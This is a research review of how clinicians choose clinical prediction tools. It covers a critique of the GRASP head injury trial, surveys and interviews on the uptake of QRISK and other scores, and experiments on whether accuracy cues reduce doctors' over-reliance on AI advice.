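The score of 53.7% without GRASP is less impressive given that random guessing would score 30%. If everyone either knew the right answer or guessed at random, only about a third of participants would have to know it to produce that score. By the same reasoning, the score of 88.1% with GRASP means that about five in six knew the answer. This model is crude, since many people would have had a vague idea and ruled out one or two tools, but it suggests that GRASP's effect on knowledge was larger than the raw scores imply.

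The baseline is slightly too high for the choice without GRASP, because the adult screen included an "I don't know" option, which was presumably scored as wrong. People picking at random among all six options in both sets would have scored 25%.

### Familiarity and years in practice

Khalifa and colleagues also compared participants by their familiarity with head injury tools. At the end of the survey, 108 people agreed that they were familiar with the tools. The researchers classed the other 81 who answered the question as unfamiliar, including 18 who neither agreed nor disagreed.

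| Group | People | Correct without GRASP | Correct with GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar with the tools | 108 | 67.0% | 89.6% |
| Not familiar | 81 | 36.3% | 85.0% |
| Emergency medicine | 94 | 72.5% | 93.4% |
| Other specialties | 95 | 36.2% | 83.0% |
| Physicians | 130 | 61.4% | 89.0% |
| Other professionals | 59 | 37.3% | 84.7% |
| Under 15 years' experience | 94 | 58.7% | 87.0% |
| 15 years or more | 95 | 48.9% | 88.3% |

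Without GRASP, people unfamiliar with the tools did little better than chance. They scored 36%, and a group of 81 people choosing at random would do at least that well about 15% of the time. They had the original papers and the internet, but these seem to have helped very little.

They rated their confidence at 3.3 out of 5 on average, only half a point below the familiar group, who were right nearly twice as often. Physicians and other professionals were almost equally confident (3.6 and 3.5), although the physicians scored 24 points higher. A department head would therefore learn little about who was right by asking colleagues how sure they were.

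GRASP reduced the gap between the familiar and unfamiliar groups from 31 points to five. Khalifa and colleagues stress that unfamiliar participants with GRASP (85%) did better than familiar ones without it (67%). They found the same pattern for physicians and other professionals, and for emergency medicine and other specialties. This is true of the task they set, but the table made that task so easy that a reader with no medical training could also have picked the highest grade.

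GRASP reduced errors by a similar proportion whether or not participants knew the tools. The error rate fell from 33% to about 10% among familiar participants, or by roughly two thirds, and from 64% to 15% among unfamiliar participants, or by about three quarters. The drop in percentage points was larger for the unfamiliar group mainly because they had more errors to correct.

Experience gave no visible advantage. Without GRASP, participants with at least 15 years' experience scored 49%, while those with less scored 59%. Long-serving clinicians may have learned their habits before the newer tools existed, since PECARN dates from 2009. But the gap could equally be due to chance, because two groups of this size would differ by ten points or more about one time in six even if experience had no effect. By contrast, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar participants is far too large to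 be due to chance.

Familiarity probably helped because the correct answers were also well-known tools. PECARN had more than twice as many citations as any other children's tool in the table. Anyone familiar with children's head injury tools has probably heard of it and could have chosen it just by recognising the name. If the best-known tool had been a poor one, familiarity could have lowered the scores. Participants also rated their familiarity after making both choices, so some may have rated it higher because they found the task easy.

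Familiarity and experience were not randomised, and the groups overlap. Emergency physicians, for instance, would tend to fall into several of the high-scoring groups, and the published comparisons don't separate these influences. The researchers also compared participants by age and sex. Men and women scored almost the same without GRASP, but with it, women scored 97% and men 82%. None of the trial's hypotheses predicted this difference, which is a reason not to rely much on any single subgroup result.

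### What counted as a correct choice

The researchers defined the best tool as the one with the most validation in the literature or implementation in practice. A GRASP grade summarises just those things, so participants with GRASP were effectively given the correct answers.

Participants could have ignored the grade column and found the correct tools from either the citation counts or the number of studies, because the correct tools had the most of both. A table with only citation counts might have worked just as well. This matters because trained people take a long time to grade a tool, whereas anyone can look up its citations in seconds.

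Some participants without GRASP may not have known how their answers would be marked. The paper says participants were choosing the most validated or implemented tool, but the question on the adult screen without GRASP, which Khalifa and colleagues reproduce, was only "Which predictive tool would you choose?" The survey's first page explained what GRASP measures, but did not say that the same criteria would determine the correct answer. Some people may have lost marks because they answered a different but sensible question.

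This could happen with the Kimberley Hospital Rule. Its developers in South Africa designed it for hospitals with too few resources to give an urgent scan to every patient who might benefit. A department head at such a hospital might reasonably prefer it, or at least want to test it first. In the trial, this answer was marked wrong because the rule had only one study and a grade of C3. Khalifa and colleagues write that GRASP is not meant to be prescriptive and that a high-grade tool may not suit a different country or population, but their scoring did not allow for this.

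PECARN is still a good choice on grounds independent of GRASP, because it missed fewer injuries than CHALICE when Babl and colleagues compared them. A panel of emergency doctors who had never heard of GRASP would probably have chosen PECARN too.

The adult answers are less secure. The Canadian CT Head Rule got only a C1, because the graders judged that the studies of its impact were negative on balance. It counted as correct because it had the most validation and was in use, and no other adult tool had a higher grade. CATCH, a children's tool, also got a C1 but counted as wrong. "Correct" therefore meant the tool on the list with the best evidence, which may not be a tool worth adopting. A cautious department head might have decided from the adult table to adopt none of the five.

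### What participants had without GRASP

Participants could not have found the answer in the papers they received in place of GRASP, because each paper was the first description of a tool and so predated other researchers' findings about it. PECARN's paper came out in 2009, and the two impact studies that Khalifa and colleagues cite in its favour appeared in 2012 and 2017. The original papers on the two correct adult tools date from 2000 and 2001, and the validations that the researchers cite date from 2005 to 2013.

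To find the most validated tool, participants without GRASP had to know the later research already or search for it. Few can have searched for long, since half of them spent 2.2 minutes or less on the page, which is too short to read five research papers. The trial therefore compared choosing from a table of grades with what was, for most people without GRASP, a quick choice based on memory and a few lines of description.

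This may be quite realistic. Busy clinicians choose from memory, and GRASP exists because they don't have time to read the papers. The comparison is a fair enough test of whether a summary is better than what clinicians would otherwise do.

The trial is a poor test of whether the structure of the summary matters, because participants with GRASP had more facts as well as a better layout. A third condition, with the same later studies described in an ordinary paragraph, could have separated the two effects. If clinicians had done as well with that paragraph as with GRASP, the benefit would have come from the information, and the grading system would have added little.

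### Who took part and who ran the trial

A response rate of 5.9% leaves plenty of room for bias. Most of the loss came before anyone saw the tools, because only 242 of the 3,282 people invited opened the survey, and 80% of those gave a valid response. The main concern is therefore that people who chose to click on an email about an evidence-based framework may differ from those who didn't. Khalifa and colleagues had expected a response rate of about 10% and blame the shortfall partly on the lack of incentives.

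The people who did respond were unusually expert. The researchers had found them all through published work, and 114 of the 194 were consultants. There were 13 senior nurses and no junior ones. The people Khalifa and colleagues thank by name include Ewout Steyerberg, who wrote a textbook on clinical prediction models, and a Peter Dayan, presumably the P. S. Dayan who helped to develop PECARN. Ordinary clinicians would probably know less about the tools and score lower without a summary, leaving more room for improvement. But they might be less comfortable with a table of evidence levels, or less inclined to trust it. The trial can't show which would matter more.

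The same team developed GRASP, graded the tools, chose which ones to include, decided which answers were correct and analysed the results. The grading system and its evaluation were parts of a single doctoral project, according to *Developing an evidence-based framework for grading and assessment of clinical predictive tools*. The authors declared no conflicts of interest, and an Australian government research training programme funded them but had no role in the study. There is no sign of impropriety, but people who have spent years on a system will naturally think of test cases in which it does well. An independent team might have picked a field where the evidence was less one-sided.

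The researchers did not register the trial in advance, on the grounds that it involved no patients, medications or treatments. Registration lets readers check whether researchers changed their outcomes or analysis after seeing the data. The lack of it matters little for the main result, which would hold under almost any reasonable analysis. It matters more for the subgroups, because readers cannot tell which comparisons and cutoffs, such as 15 years of experience, the researchers had planned.

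### Nobody saw a wrong grade

Every participant who followed the grades chose the right tool, so the trial measured whether people would accept good advice and could not detect over-reliance. To detect over-reliance, the researchers would have had to show some participants a misleading table, such as one with the grades of PECARN and Atabaki swapped, and count how many chose the wrong tool as a result. Lyell and colleagues planted errors of this kind in their prescribing experiment.

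With GRASP, 171 of the 194 participants chose a top-graded tool, and they reported relying heavily on the information provided. This gives some reason for concern, because many of them would probably have followed the top grade even if it had been wrong. Participants who already knew the tools might have noticed something odd, but the others would have had little to check the grade against except the full reports and the internet. The researchers can't know how many would have checked, because no one needed to.

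A grade can also mislead without being a mistake. Trained graders sometimes disagree, grades go out of date, and an accurate grade can still point to the wrong tool for a particular hospital. Higher confidence helps when the choice is right, but in these cases it could make people less likely to look further.

The choice was also hypothetical, and participants made it alone. A real department head would have to persuade colleagues, change software and perhaps replace a rule that everyone was used to. Evidence may count for less in those conditions. In *Influence of research evidence on the use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, for example, a family physician kept using a heart-risk equation despite knowing that it was inaccurate for some patients. The head injury trial measured nothing after the choice, so it does not show whether clinicians would consult the tool they had picked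 or give its output the right weight.

### Other experiments on choosing tools

As of December 2026, no one seems to have replicated the trial or run any other randomised comparison of clinicians choosing among real predictive tools with and without a summary of the evidence. The evidence that structured summaries improve the choice of tool therefore comes from one experiment in one field of medicine. A few related studies exist, but each tests something else.

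The nearest study is a discrete choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between made-up products so that researchers can work out which features matter to them. *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) asked 114 German radiologists to choose ten times between two AI tools, or to take neither. A short table gave each tool's type of supplier, task, quality, time saved and price per scan. The radiologists cared more about saving time than about quality, and the type of supplier made no significant difference.

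The study compared only tools that were at least as good as the radiologist, so the finding that time mattered more than quality does not mean that radiologists would accept a bad tool to save time. The two levels of quality were "same", meaning that the tool would find what the radiologist would find, and "better", meaning that it would also find things the radiologist would miss. Von Wedel and Hagist had originally included "worse", but they dropped it because radiologists in the pilot interviews avoided every tool with that label.

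The result is still relevant to GRASP because it suggests that clinicians choosing freely from a structured description may care most about something a grade leaves out, such as whether the tool will help them read scans faster. The GRASP trial couldn't detect this, because it had a fixed right answer that depended only on the evidence. But the German experiment can't show whether descriptions help, since every radiologist had them.

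*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that used real models. The researchers wanted to know whether clinicians could tell apart two prostate cancer models that performed about equally well but behaved differently. Six clinicians each compared the models on 36 patients. For each patient, they saw charts of how much each input had contributed to the two predictions, and picked the prediction that looked better. Unlike a GRASP summary, the charts covered one patient at a time and did not show how often either model had been right.

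*Understanding Physician's Perspectives on AI in Health Care* is a protocol for a larger randomised study, with a target of 420 US physicians in family or internal medicine. The study randomly assigns each physician to receive more or less information about an AI tool in a written case, so it tests the effect of information more cleanly than the GRASP trial. However, the case involves a single tool, so physicians can only accept or reject its help, not choose a better tool.

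## Surveys and interviews on how clinicians choose tools

In the head injury trial, most clinicians picked the tool with the best evidence once they saw a table of grades, but hardly any clinicians have such a table at work. Clinicians usually tell researchers that they use a particular tool because a guideline recommends it, their software calculates it, their colleagues use it or they learned it in training. Evidence still affects the choice, but mainly through the people who write guidelines and design software.

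### How QRISK replaced Framingham in British general practice

British GPs changed their main tool for predicting heart attacks and strokes within a few years. *GPs’ familiarity with and use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules* (Ban, Perera and Stevens, 2020) surveyed 401 GPs in June 2019. It recruited from the same online network of doctors as *Clinical prediction rules in practice* (Plüddemann, Wallace and colleagues, 2014) and asked nearly the same questions. The 2014 figures below are the 2019 figures minus the changes that Ban and colleagues report.

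| Tool and what it predicts | Used, 2014 survey | Used, 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK (cardiovascular disease) | 65% | 96% |
| Framingham (cardiovascular disease) | 86% | 47% |
| Joint British Societies calculator (cardiovascular disease) | 84% | 38% |
| CHADS (stroke in atrial fibrillation) | 43% | 97% |
| Wells score (clot in a leg vein) | 59% | 93% |
| Wells score (clot in the lung) | 38% | 82% |

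These figures include GPs who used a tool only rarely. For example, 82% used the Wells score for lung clots, but only 48% used it in most or all relevant cases.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised GPs to use Framingham in 2008. Studies comparing Framingham with QRISK in British patients then found that QRISK consistently did better, and in 2014 NICE recommended QRISK instead. Ban and colleagues think this may explain the change. If so, the research determined which tool GPs used, even if few GPs read it.

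When Plüddemann and colleagues surveyed GPs during the changeover, 22% had not heard of QRISK or were unsure whether they had, compared with under 2% for Framingham. A GP who chose the better-known tool would have chosen the less accurate one. In the GRASP trial, by contrast, the best-known tools were also the correct ones.

In 2019, nearly 95% of GPs still knew of Framingham, but more than half never used it. The share who didn't recognise the Joint British Societies calculator rose from 7% to 37%. Part of that rise may be because the later survey named a newer version. Newer GPs may also never have come across a calculator that their colleagues had stopped using.

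### Software and guidelines

GPs used a tool far more regularly if they reported that it was part of their electronic records. The table shows the share of GPs who used each tool in most or all relevant cases.

| Tool | GPs who reported it in their software | All other GPs |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK | 92% | 56% |
| CHADS | 93% | 67% |
| Wells score, leg | 90% | 53% |
| Wells score, lung | 73% | 33% |
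| Framingham | 13% | 3% |

The gaps are large, but software may not have caused all of them. A GP who uses QRISK every day knows that it is in the software, but one who never uses it may not have noticed. The tools most often found in the software were also the ones that UK guidelines recommended, so the guidelines may explain some of the difference. Having a tool in the software also doesn't seem to be enough to get GPs to use it regularly, since 30 of the 56 GPs who had Framingham in their records system used it rarely or never.

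Both surveys also asked GPs why they used prediction tools. In the 2014 survey, 84% said they used cardiovascular risk tools to guide treatment, 67% to comply with guidelines or a national payment scheme, and 55% to inform patients. About a quarter said the software produced the score automatically. The 2019 answers were similar for cardiovascular risk, but for stroke and blood clots, the share citing guidelines or payment rose from 26% to 55%, and the share using no tool fell from 18% to under 1%.

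The listed reasons did not include accuracy or evidence, so the answers show why GPs use prediction tools at all but give little information about why they would choose QRISK over Framingham.

### Leaving the evidence to somebody else

Interviews give a better idea of how clinicians choose between rival tools. *Influence of research evidence on the use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules* is based on interviews with 15 primary care clinicians in Washington state and Idaho in 2020. In a questionnaire beforehand, 14 of the 15 said they considered evidence when choosing a cardiovascular tool, but in the interviews several turned out to know little about the evidence behind the tools they used.

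The researchers describe two patterns. In "seek and judge", clinicians look for studies and let the findings influence their choice. One internist read the early studies of two chest pain scores and began using the newer one for some patients. In "be acquainted and assume", clinicians learn of the research from a lecture, an email or a colleague and assume someone else has checked it. A family physician assumed that "somebody smarter than me already thought through this".

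These are better understood as habits than as types of clinician, because some clinicians showed both. One resident felt comfortable reading research papers but often used a heart-risk equation without having looked up the studies behind it. An internist who described appraising research methods had used the same tool since training. This internist had come across a few others and suspected that familiarity with the first was the reason for not using them.

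Even clinicians who read studies often judged them by sample size, P value or funding source rather than by design. Many also asked a more useful question, whether the patients resembled their own. Recent graduates were more often confident in reading research. Some senior doctors doubted their own ability. One of them, who had long experience as a researcher, thought it unrealistic to expect ordinary clinicians to appraise studies themselves.

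When clinicians did not rely on evidence, they relied heavily on endorsement. They trusted guidelines from specialist societies, often without knowing how the societies had reached their recommendations. They also used the tools their colleagues used. One family physician chose tools that local hospital doctors knew, because quoting a familiar score made it easier to discuss a patient with them. A tool with a higher GRASP grade would be less useful for that purpose if the hospital doctors had never heard of it.

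### Awareness without use

Clinicians can't choose a tool they have never heard of, but many don't use the ones they know. *International survey of emergency physicians' awareness and use* (2008) covered two Canadian rules, including the Canadian CT Head Rule, one of the correct answers in the GRASP trial. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2023), in *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries*, reviewed 39 studies and give these figures for emergency doctors:

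| Region | Aware of the CT head rule | Use it always or most of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 86% | 57% |
| Australasia | 82% | 32% |
| UK | 66% | 21% |
| US | 31% | 12% |

Assuming that everyone who used the rule also knew of it, about two thirds of the Canadian doctors who knew the rule used it regularly, compared with fewer than two in five in the other three regions. Australasian doctors were almost as likely as Canadian doctors to know the rule, so awareness can't explain why Canadians used it more. Local habit may explain the difference, since Canadian researchers developed the rule and Canadian doctors were more likely to work with people who used it. In another study in the review, half of the clinicians agreed that they would adopt the rule if colleagues were using it and were happy with it.

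Canadian doctors also seemed less likely to want a new rule where they already had a local one. Eagles, Stiell and colleagues (2008), in *International Survey of Emergency Physicians’ Priorities for Clinical Decision Rules*, asked 1,150 emergency doctors which problems most needed a new rule. The use of CT scans for lung clots was chosen by 22% of Canadians, compared with 30% of doctors overall. Eagles and colleagues suggest that more Canadians may already have known the Wells criteria, which come from Canada. They surveyed doctors in 2005 and 2006, so the figures are weak evidence of which rules doctors know now.

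Clinicians may also know a rule's name without knowing its content. Kharel and colleagues reviewed a study in which physicians answered five questions about the Ottawa knee rule and its use. Most got four right, but only 2% got all five.

### Local policy and the doctor's own judgement

Brown, Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding clinical prediction models as ‘innovations’*, emailed a survey to 956 family physician trainers and trainees in North West England, and 138 replied. Respondents ranked their top three barriers to using prediction tools, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Lack of time scored 163 out of a possible 414, just ahead of tools not being relevant to every patient (161) and poor integration with electronic records (147). Not knowing which tool to use came fourth, with 103. A table of grades would most directly remove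 this fourth barrier, so it could help these doctors, but most of their complaints would remain.

Brown and colleagues also held two focus groups, each with nine clinicians. Nearly all the participants said requirements from national guidelines, local policy or the payment scheme were among the strongest influences. One doctor said, "I only use them because we are told to use them in guidance". In the survey, earning points under the payment scheme ranked almost last among the advantages of prediction tools, with a score of 21. The two results are compatible, because a doctor may use a tool to satisfy a rule without seeing that as an advantage. But a researcher who had only the survey would have badly underestimated how much requirements matter.

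Doctors in the groups also described leaving out scores they disagreed with. One trainee said that older women with chronically swollen legs always get a high Wells score for a leg clot, and that the trainee left the score out of the notes when sure there was no clot. Other doctors recorded low scores to protect themselves legally, but avoided calculating a score they expected to be high and wrong. When referring patients to hospital, they usually mentioned a score that supported the referral and often omitted one that did not.

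Some of this is sensible, because a score designed for new symptoms may be misleading for someone whose legs are always swollen. But the same habit would also suppress a correct warning. It also distorts the records, so a researcher who later compared recorded scores with doctors' decisions would find more agreement than there really was.

Doctors can also come to trust a tool because it usually agrees with them, even though agreement doesn't show that the tool is accurate. They learn little this way about the cases where they and the tool disagree, which are the cases where it could prevent a mistake or cause one.

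### Residents and senior doctors

*From Calculation to Communication* (2024) reports interviews with 20 US physicians in community clinics, who between them mentioned at least 20 risk calculators. Residents, who are still in specialist training, tended to use a wider variety of calculators, and to use them more often, than attending physicians, who have finished training. The physicians generally used scores to improve or confirm their own judgement and gave relatively little thought to the limits of the estimates.

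The British focus groups suggest two reasons for the difference. Experienced doctors felt more confident without a score, and many had trained before scores were common. Trainees had also worked more recently in hospitals, where some emergency departments build their assessment forms around risk scores. One trainee said that individual doctors had much more choice in general practice.

The difference may depend less on years of experience than on when and where people trained. If so, today's residents may keep using their calculators as they become senior. This explanation would also fit the GRASP trial, in which long experience gave no visible advantage. None of the interviews tested whether residents chose better tools, and using more tools doesn't necessarily mean choosing better ones.

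### What clinicians want to know about AI tools

Many clinicians also assume that someone else has checked their AI tools. For *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026) interviewed 55 people in Denmark, Germany, Poland and Sweden, including clinicians, hospital managers, IT staff and developers. One radiologist had no time to check tools and assumed that someone responsible had approved "every icon that lands on my desktop". Goerss and colleagues call this a dangerous gap in responsibility, because they think current certification rules suit AI poorly and leave quality control to users.

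People still wanted to know a tool's purpose, its advantage over the current standard, its accuracy, its training data, how developers had validated it, its limitations and how someone could misuse it. They also wanted to know which features of a case had led to a particular prediction. Most of this is standard content for a model card, but a general document can't include the reasons for one patient's prediction. A urologist suggested a "More Information" button for cases in which a doctor doubted the result.

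In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians at specialist Dutch hospitals and eight people who develop or introduce AI in healthcare. They showed each participant a model card, a Model Facts label and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in academic papers. A researcher had filled in all three for the same model.

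The participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most. One clinician thought Model Facts was fine for applying a model in the clinic but preferred TRIPOD-AI for background. Participants also liked TRIPOD-AI because it looked like a research paper, though some clinicians said they might as well read the paper itself. Nobody considered any of the three sufficient.

Clinicians most wanted to know whether the model suited their patient. They asked where the training data came from, which patients the developers had excluded and whether some groups were much rarer in it than others. For instance, if nearly all the training patients had the same stage of cancer, a doctor would want to know whether the model also worked for the next stage. Model Facts lacked some of this information, including the number of patients.

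Clinicians also found the AUC hard to use. They wanted to see sensitivity, specificity and false positives at a relevant cut-off, and to know when a model was good enough to act on. One clinician could work out what the measures meant but could not immediately tell whether a given value was good. Mingels and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians did not understand the table of performance and validation results on a Model Facts label.

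The participants disagreed about warnings. Some of the AI experts wanted software to block predictions for patients outside a model's intended range. Several clinicians objected, and one pointed out that a 72-year-old may be fitter than someone in their sixties, so a doctor should decide whether an age limit applies. They also expected people to ignore pop-ups and forget disclaimers.

The preference for Model Facts is weak evidence that it is the best design. Everyone saw the three documents in the same order, and the documents differed in layout as well as content, with one using bullet points, another prose and another a table. Participants may have disliked the model card's format or its place in the sequence. Only eight clinicians took part. Another 18 declined, eight of them for lack of time, and clinicians that busy may be the ones who most need a short summary.

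Clinicians also do not necessarily ask for the information that would help them. Participants wanted to know the number of training patients as a sign of reliability, but external validation would be better evidence. They also wanted more detail, while admitting that they or their colleagues would not have time to read it. They proposed a short summary inside the software, with further detail on request. Mingels and colleagues did not test whether clinicians would open such a summary during ordinary work.

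### A briefing on a chest X-ray tool

A briefing in Singapore shows how one performance figure can reassure a doctor. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic that had introduced an AI tool to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Doctors could act on a normal result straight away. Radiologists read the abnormal X-rays the same day and the rest later, and the clinic could recall patients if the tool had missed something.

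A 27-year-old doctor remembered from the briefing that the tool's sensitivity was "quite high", and felt reassured that an X-ray it labelled normal probably was. Her confidence was reasonable, since the sensitivity was 93.2% in an earlier local test. But the negative predictive value, which directly measures how often a normal result is correct, was 91.3%, so about nine in every 100 normal results in that test were wrong.

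That figure may not apply to the clinic's own patients, because it depends on how common abnormal X-rays are. The test also found a specificity of 71.7% and a positive predictive value of 76.7%, and these four figures are consistent only if about half of the X-rays in the test were abnormal. The share at the clinic could be quite different.

Between May and July 2025, the tool labelled 410 of the clinic's 587 X-rays (70%) abnormal. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same as in the test, about 64% of the X-rays must really have been abnormal. That seems high, since Kuang and colleagues note that many primary care X-rays show nothing clinically important. The tool may instead have raised more false alarms than the test suggested, and doctors did complain that it flagged too much. The study did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell which explanation is right, but the doctors would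 have learned more from local results than from the briefing's sensitivity figure.

Doctors trusted the tool partly because of the briefing, but also because their institution had endorsed it, colleagues had had good experiences with it, and its results matched their own readings. One doctor thought the institution would have put safeguards in place. Another wanted to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity and what standard it had been tested against, as for any other medical test.

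Family physicians in the focus groups in England used scores less when they trusted their own judgement, but in Singapore, doctors who were confident at reading X-rays found the tool more useful because they were willing to act before the radiologist reported. Less confident doctors preferred to wait for the report. A summary of the tool's accuracy might not change that, because they were partly worried about who would be legally responsible for a mistake.

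### Where self-report can mislead

Records don't always show whether clinicians describe their own behaviour accurately. Kharel and colleagues found that, in surveys, a median of 69% of emergency physicians said they used the Ottawa ankle rules always or most of the time. In one audit of 158 patients' notes, none mentioned the rules, but in other audits a median of 77% of notes contained clinical details suggesting that a doctor had used them.

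The studies covered different doctors and patients, so the figures are not directly comparable. Each measure also has weaknesses. A doctor can apply a rule without naming it in the notes, or check where an ankle hurts without having any rule in mind. Survey answers depend on memory and on what people want to believe about themselves. The 14 American clinicians who reported considering evidence may have been recalling a single occasion.

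The people who respond may also differ from other clinicians. Only 14% of those invited answered the British survey of family physicians, and nearly two thirds of the respondents had qualified within the previous five years. The 401 GPs came from an online network that stopped recruiting once it had enough people, so there is no response rate. In Singapore, the interviewer was a family physician and the interviews took place at the clinic, which may have discouraged criticism even though the researchers promised confidentiality.

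It is particularly hard to tell whether familiarity with a tool is a cause or an effect of using it. Doctors may use QRISK because they know it, but they also know it because a guideline recommends it and their software shows it to them every day. Asking them how familiar they are can't show which came first. Ban and colleagues propose tracking a tool's use over time, or comparing institutions whose software includes different tools. If use rose sharply just after a hospital added a tool to its records system, while the guidelines stayed the same, prior familiarity would be unlikely to explain the increase.

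## Experiments that tell clinicians about a tool's accuracy or reasoning

Many of the clinicians interviewed about AI tools wanted to know how accurate the tools were and why they had made a particular prediction. Researchers have tested in several experiments whether such information changes how people use the tools' advice. Unlike the GRASP trial, most of these experiments included some wrong advice, so they could detect over-reliance.

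### A trial of accuracy cues and traffic lights

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of accuracy information on 72 doctors trained to use AI. Each doctor worked through six vignettes and could consult a recommendation for each from ChatGPT-5.1, a large language model (an AI system that generates text). The researchers had planted a clinically significant error in three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw information about accuracy, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The reviewers who marked the answers did not know which group each doctor was in.

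The accuracy information consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case, and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

According to the trial's registry entry, which Lahore University of Management Sciences filed under the same title, the traffic light's colour was to depend on three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Each would rate its confidence in the recommendation, and the light would be red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the benchmark accuracy was 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 85% and 75% would average 85% and produce a red light, while three ratings of 95% would produce an orange one.

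The traffic light is therefore a second opinion on each case, but not a fully independent one, because under the registered plan one of the three raters was the model that supplied the recommendations.

The trial can't show which part helped, the benchmark figure or the case rating, because every doctor in the treatment group had both in the same panel. The two were also linked, since the benchmark figure set the threshold for a red light. Separating their effects would have required four groups: one with neither, one with only the benchmark figure, one with only the case rating and one with both.

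There are reasons to think that the case rating accounted for most of the effect. A doctor who sees a benchmark figure can expect some errors but doesn't know which recommendations are wrong. If a tool is right 80% of the time, a doctor who becomes more sceptical of everything will reject four correct recommendations for every wrong one, unless the doctor's own judgement can tell them apart. The benchmark figure was also a poor guide to the advice in this trial, because half of the recommendations contained planted errors. Any figure well above 50% would have made the advice look more reliable than it was. A red light, by contrast, could prompt the doctor to recheck the specific case that needed it.

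This is only an inference, and a doctor reminded that ChatGPT makes mistakes might have read all six recommendations more carefully. The result also doesn't show that doctors rejected more wrong advice. The 7.6 points are an average over all six cases. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it would be about 15 points in those cases, but doctors may also have made better use of the correct recommendations. The planned score gave marks for the final diagnosis, but also for the range of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them and the next steps, so doctors could raise their score by reasoning more thoroughly without changing their minds about any diagnosis.

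The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. Language models can probably spot a planted error more easily than one they would make themselves. If ChatGPT misreads a difficult case, GPT-5.1 may misread it in the same way when it rates the answer, and the other two models may agree. The doctor would then see an orange or green light beside a wrong diagnosis. Doctors would also need to know how often the light turned red for good advice, since people soon start to ignore a warning that appears too often.

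The doctors were also unusual in that the registry entry required them to have a Pakistani medical registration and at least ten hours of training on language models, including practice in evaluating their output. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined whether planted errors would mislead doctors with AI training. Doctors without such training might benefit more from a warning, or might trust a green light too much.

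### Cardiologists who knew their colleagues' scores

An experiment in Kyoto comes closer to testing general accuracy information on its own. In *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation*, Shimoo, Senoo and colleagues (2024) built a model that predicts whether a patient has had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, for more than a year. This matters to doctors because a procedure to correct the rhythm works less well when the patient has had the condition for a long time. The model correctly classified 36 of 44 test patients (82%).

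Ten cardiologists (group A) judged the same 44 patients, then judged them again with the model's answers and a chart of how much each input had contributed. Another ten (group B) did the same, but first saw group A's results so they would know how hard cardiologists found the task.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before seeing the model's answer | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Correct after seeing it | 71.6% | 68.2% |
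| Final answer differed from the model's | 17.3% | 20.9% |

Knowing the cardiologists' scores did not detectably change how often group B followed the model. Shimoo and colleagues conclude that recognising that the model is better may not be enough to change doctors' decisions. But the paper describes showing group B only the cardiologists' results and does not mention telling them the model's accuracy, which was 82%. Without that figure, they could not have known whether the model was more accurate than the cardiologists.

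The comparison would be weak even if they had known. Each group had ten cardiologists, so the study could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points. Shimoo and colleagues do not say they assigned the cardiologists at random, and group B necessarily took the test later. They also report group A's rate of disagreement as 24.3% in one place and 17.3% in others, so it isn't clear which group disagreed with the model more.

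The cardiologists were bad at choosing when to disagree with the model. Each question had only two possible answers, so a cardiologist who rejected a wrong answer from the model was automatically right. On average, cardiologists in group B disagreed with the model on about nine patients and got 30 answers right, six fewer than the model. They must therefore have rejected seven or eight of its correct answers and only one or two of its eight wrong ones.

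Part of the reason may be that the doctors and the model weighted measurements differently. Eighteen of the 20 cardiologists considered the size of the left atrium, one of the heart's chambers, important to the decision. The model gave it very little weight and relied most on heart rate. When a model seems to disregard a measurement that a doctor considers important, the doctor has a reason to distrust it in that case, whatever its average score. Some caution was also reasonable because nobody had tested the model at another hospital.

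### Performance information for patients and lay users

Two experiments with non-clinicians better separated the effects of different facts, but they measured trust rather than whether anyone made better medical decisions.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed each of 340 US patients 16 pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch that detects atrial fibrillation. For each pair, patients said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use. The labels varied on eight items, so the researchers could estimate each item's effect separately.

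| Difference between labels | Effect on chance of being trusted | Effect on chance of being accepted |
|---|---|---|
| States regulatory approval, or doesn't | 19.3 points | 13.3 points |
| High or low performance | 16.6 points | 14.9 points |
| States that a clinician checks the results, or doesn't | 15.5 points | 17.9 points |
| External or internal validation | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |

Patients evidently responded much more to performance figures than to whether the tests had been external, even though some tools, such as Epic's first sepsis model, do badly in external tests. Performance affected trust about twice as much among patients who were good at reading health information (22.0 points) as among the rest (11.1 points).

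Zhu and colleagues' patients and the cardiologists faced different tasks, so the results don't show that performance figures influence patients but not cardiologists. The patients were choosing between two devices and had no diagnosis of their own to defend, while the cardiologists had already made up their minds about each patient when they saw the model's answer. The patients' task was closer to choosing a tool, as in the GRASP trial, than to deciding whether to follow a tool's advice.

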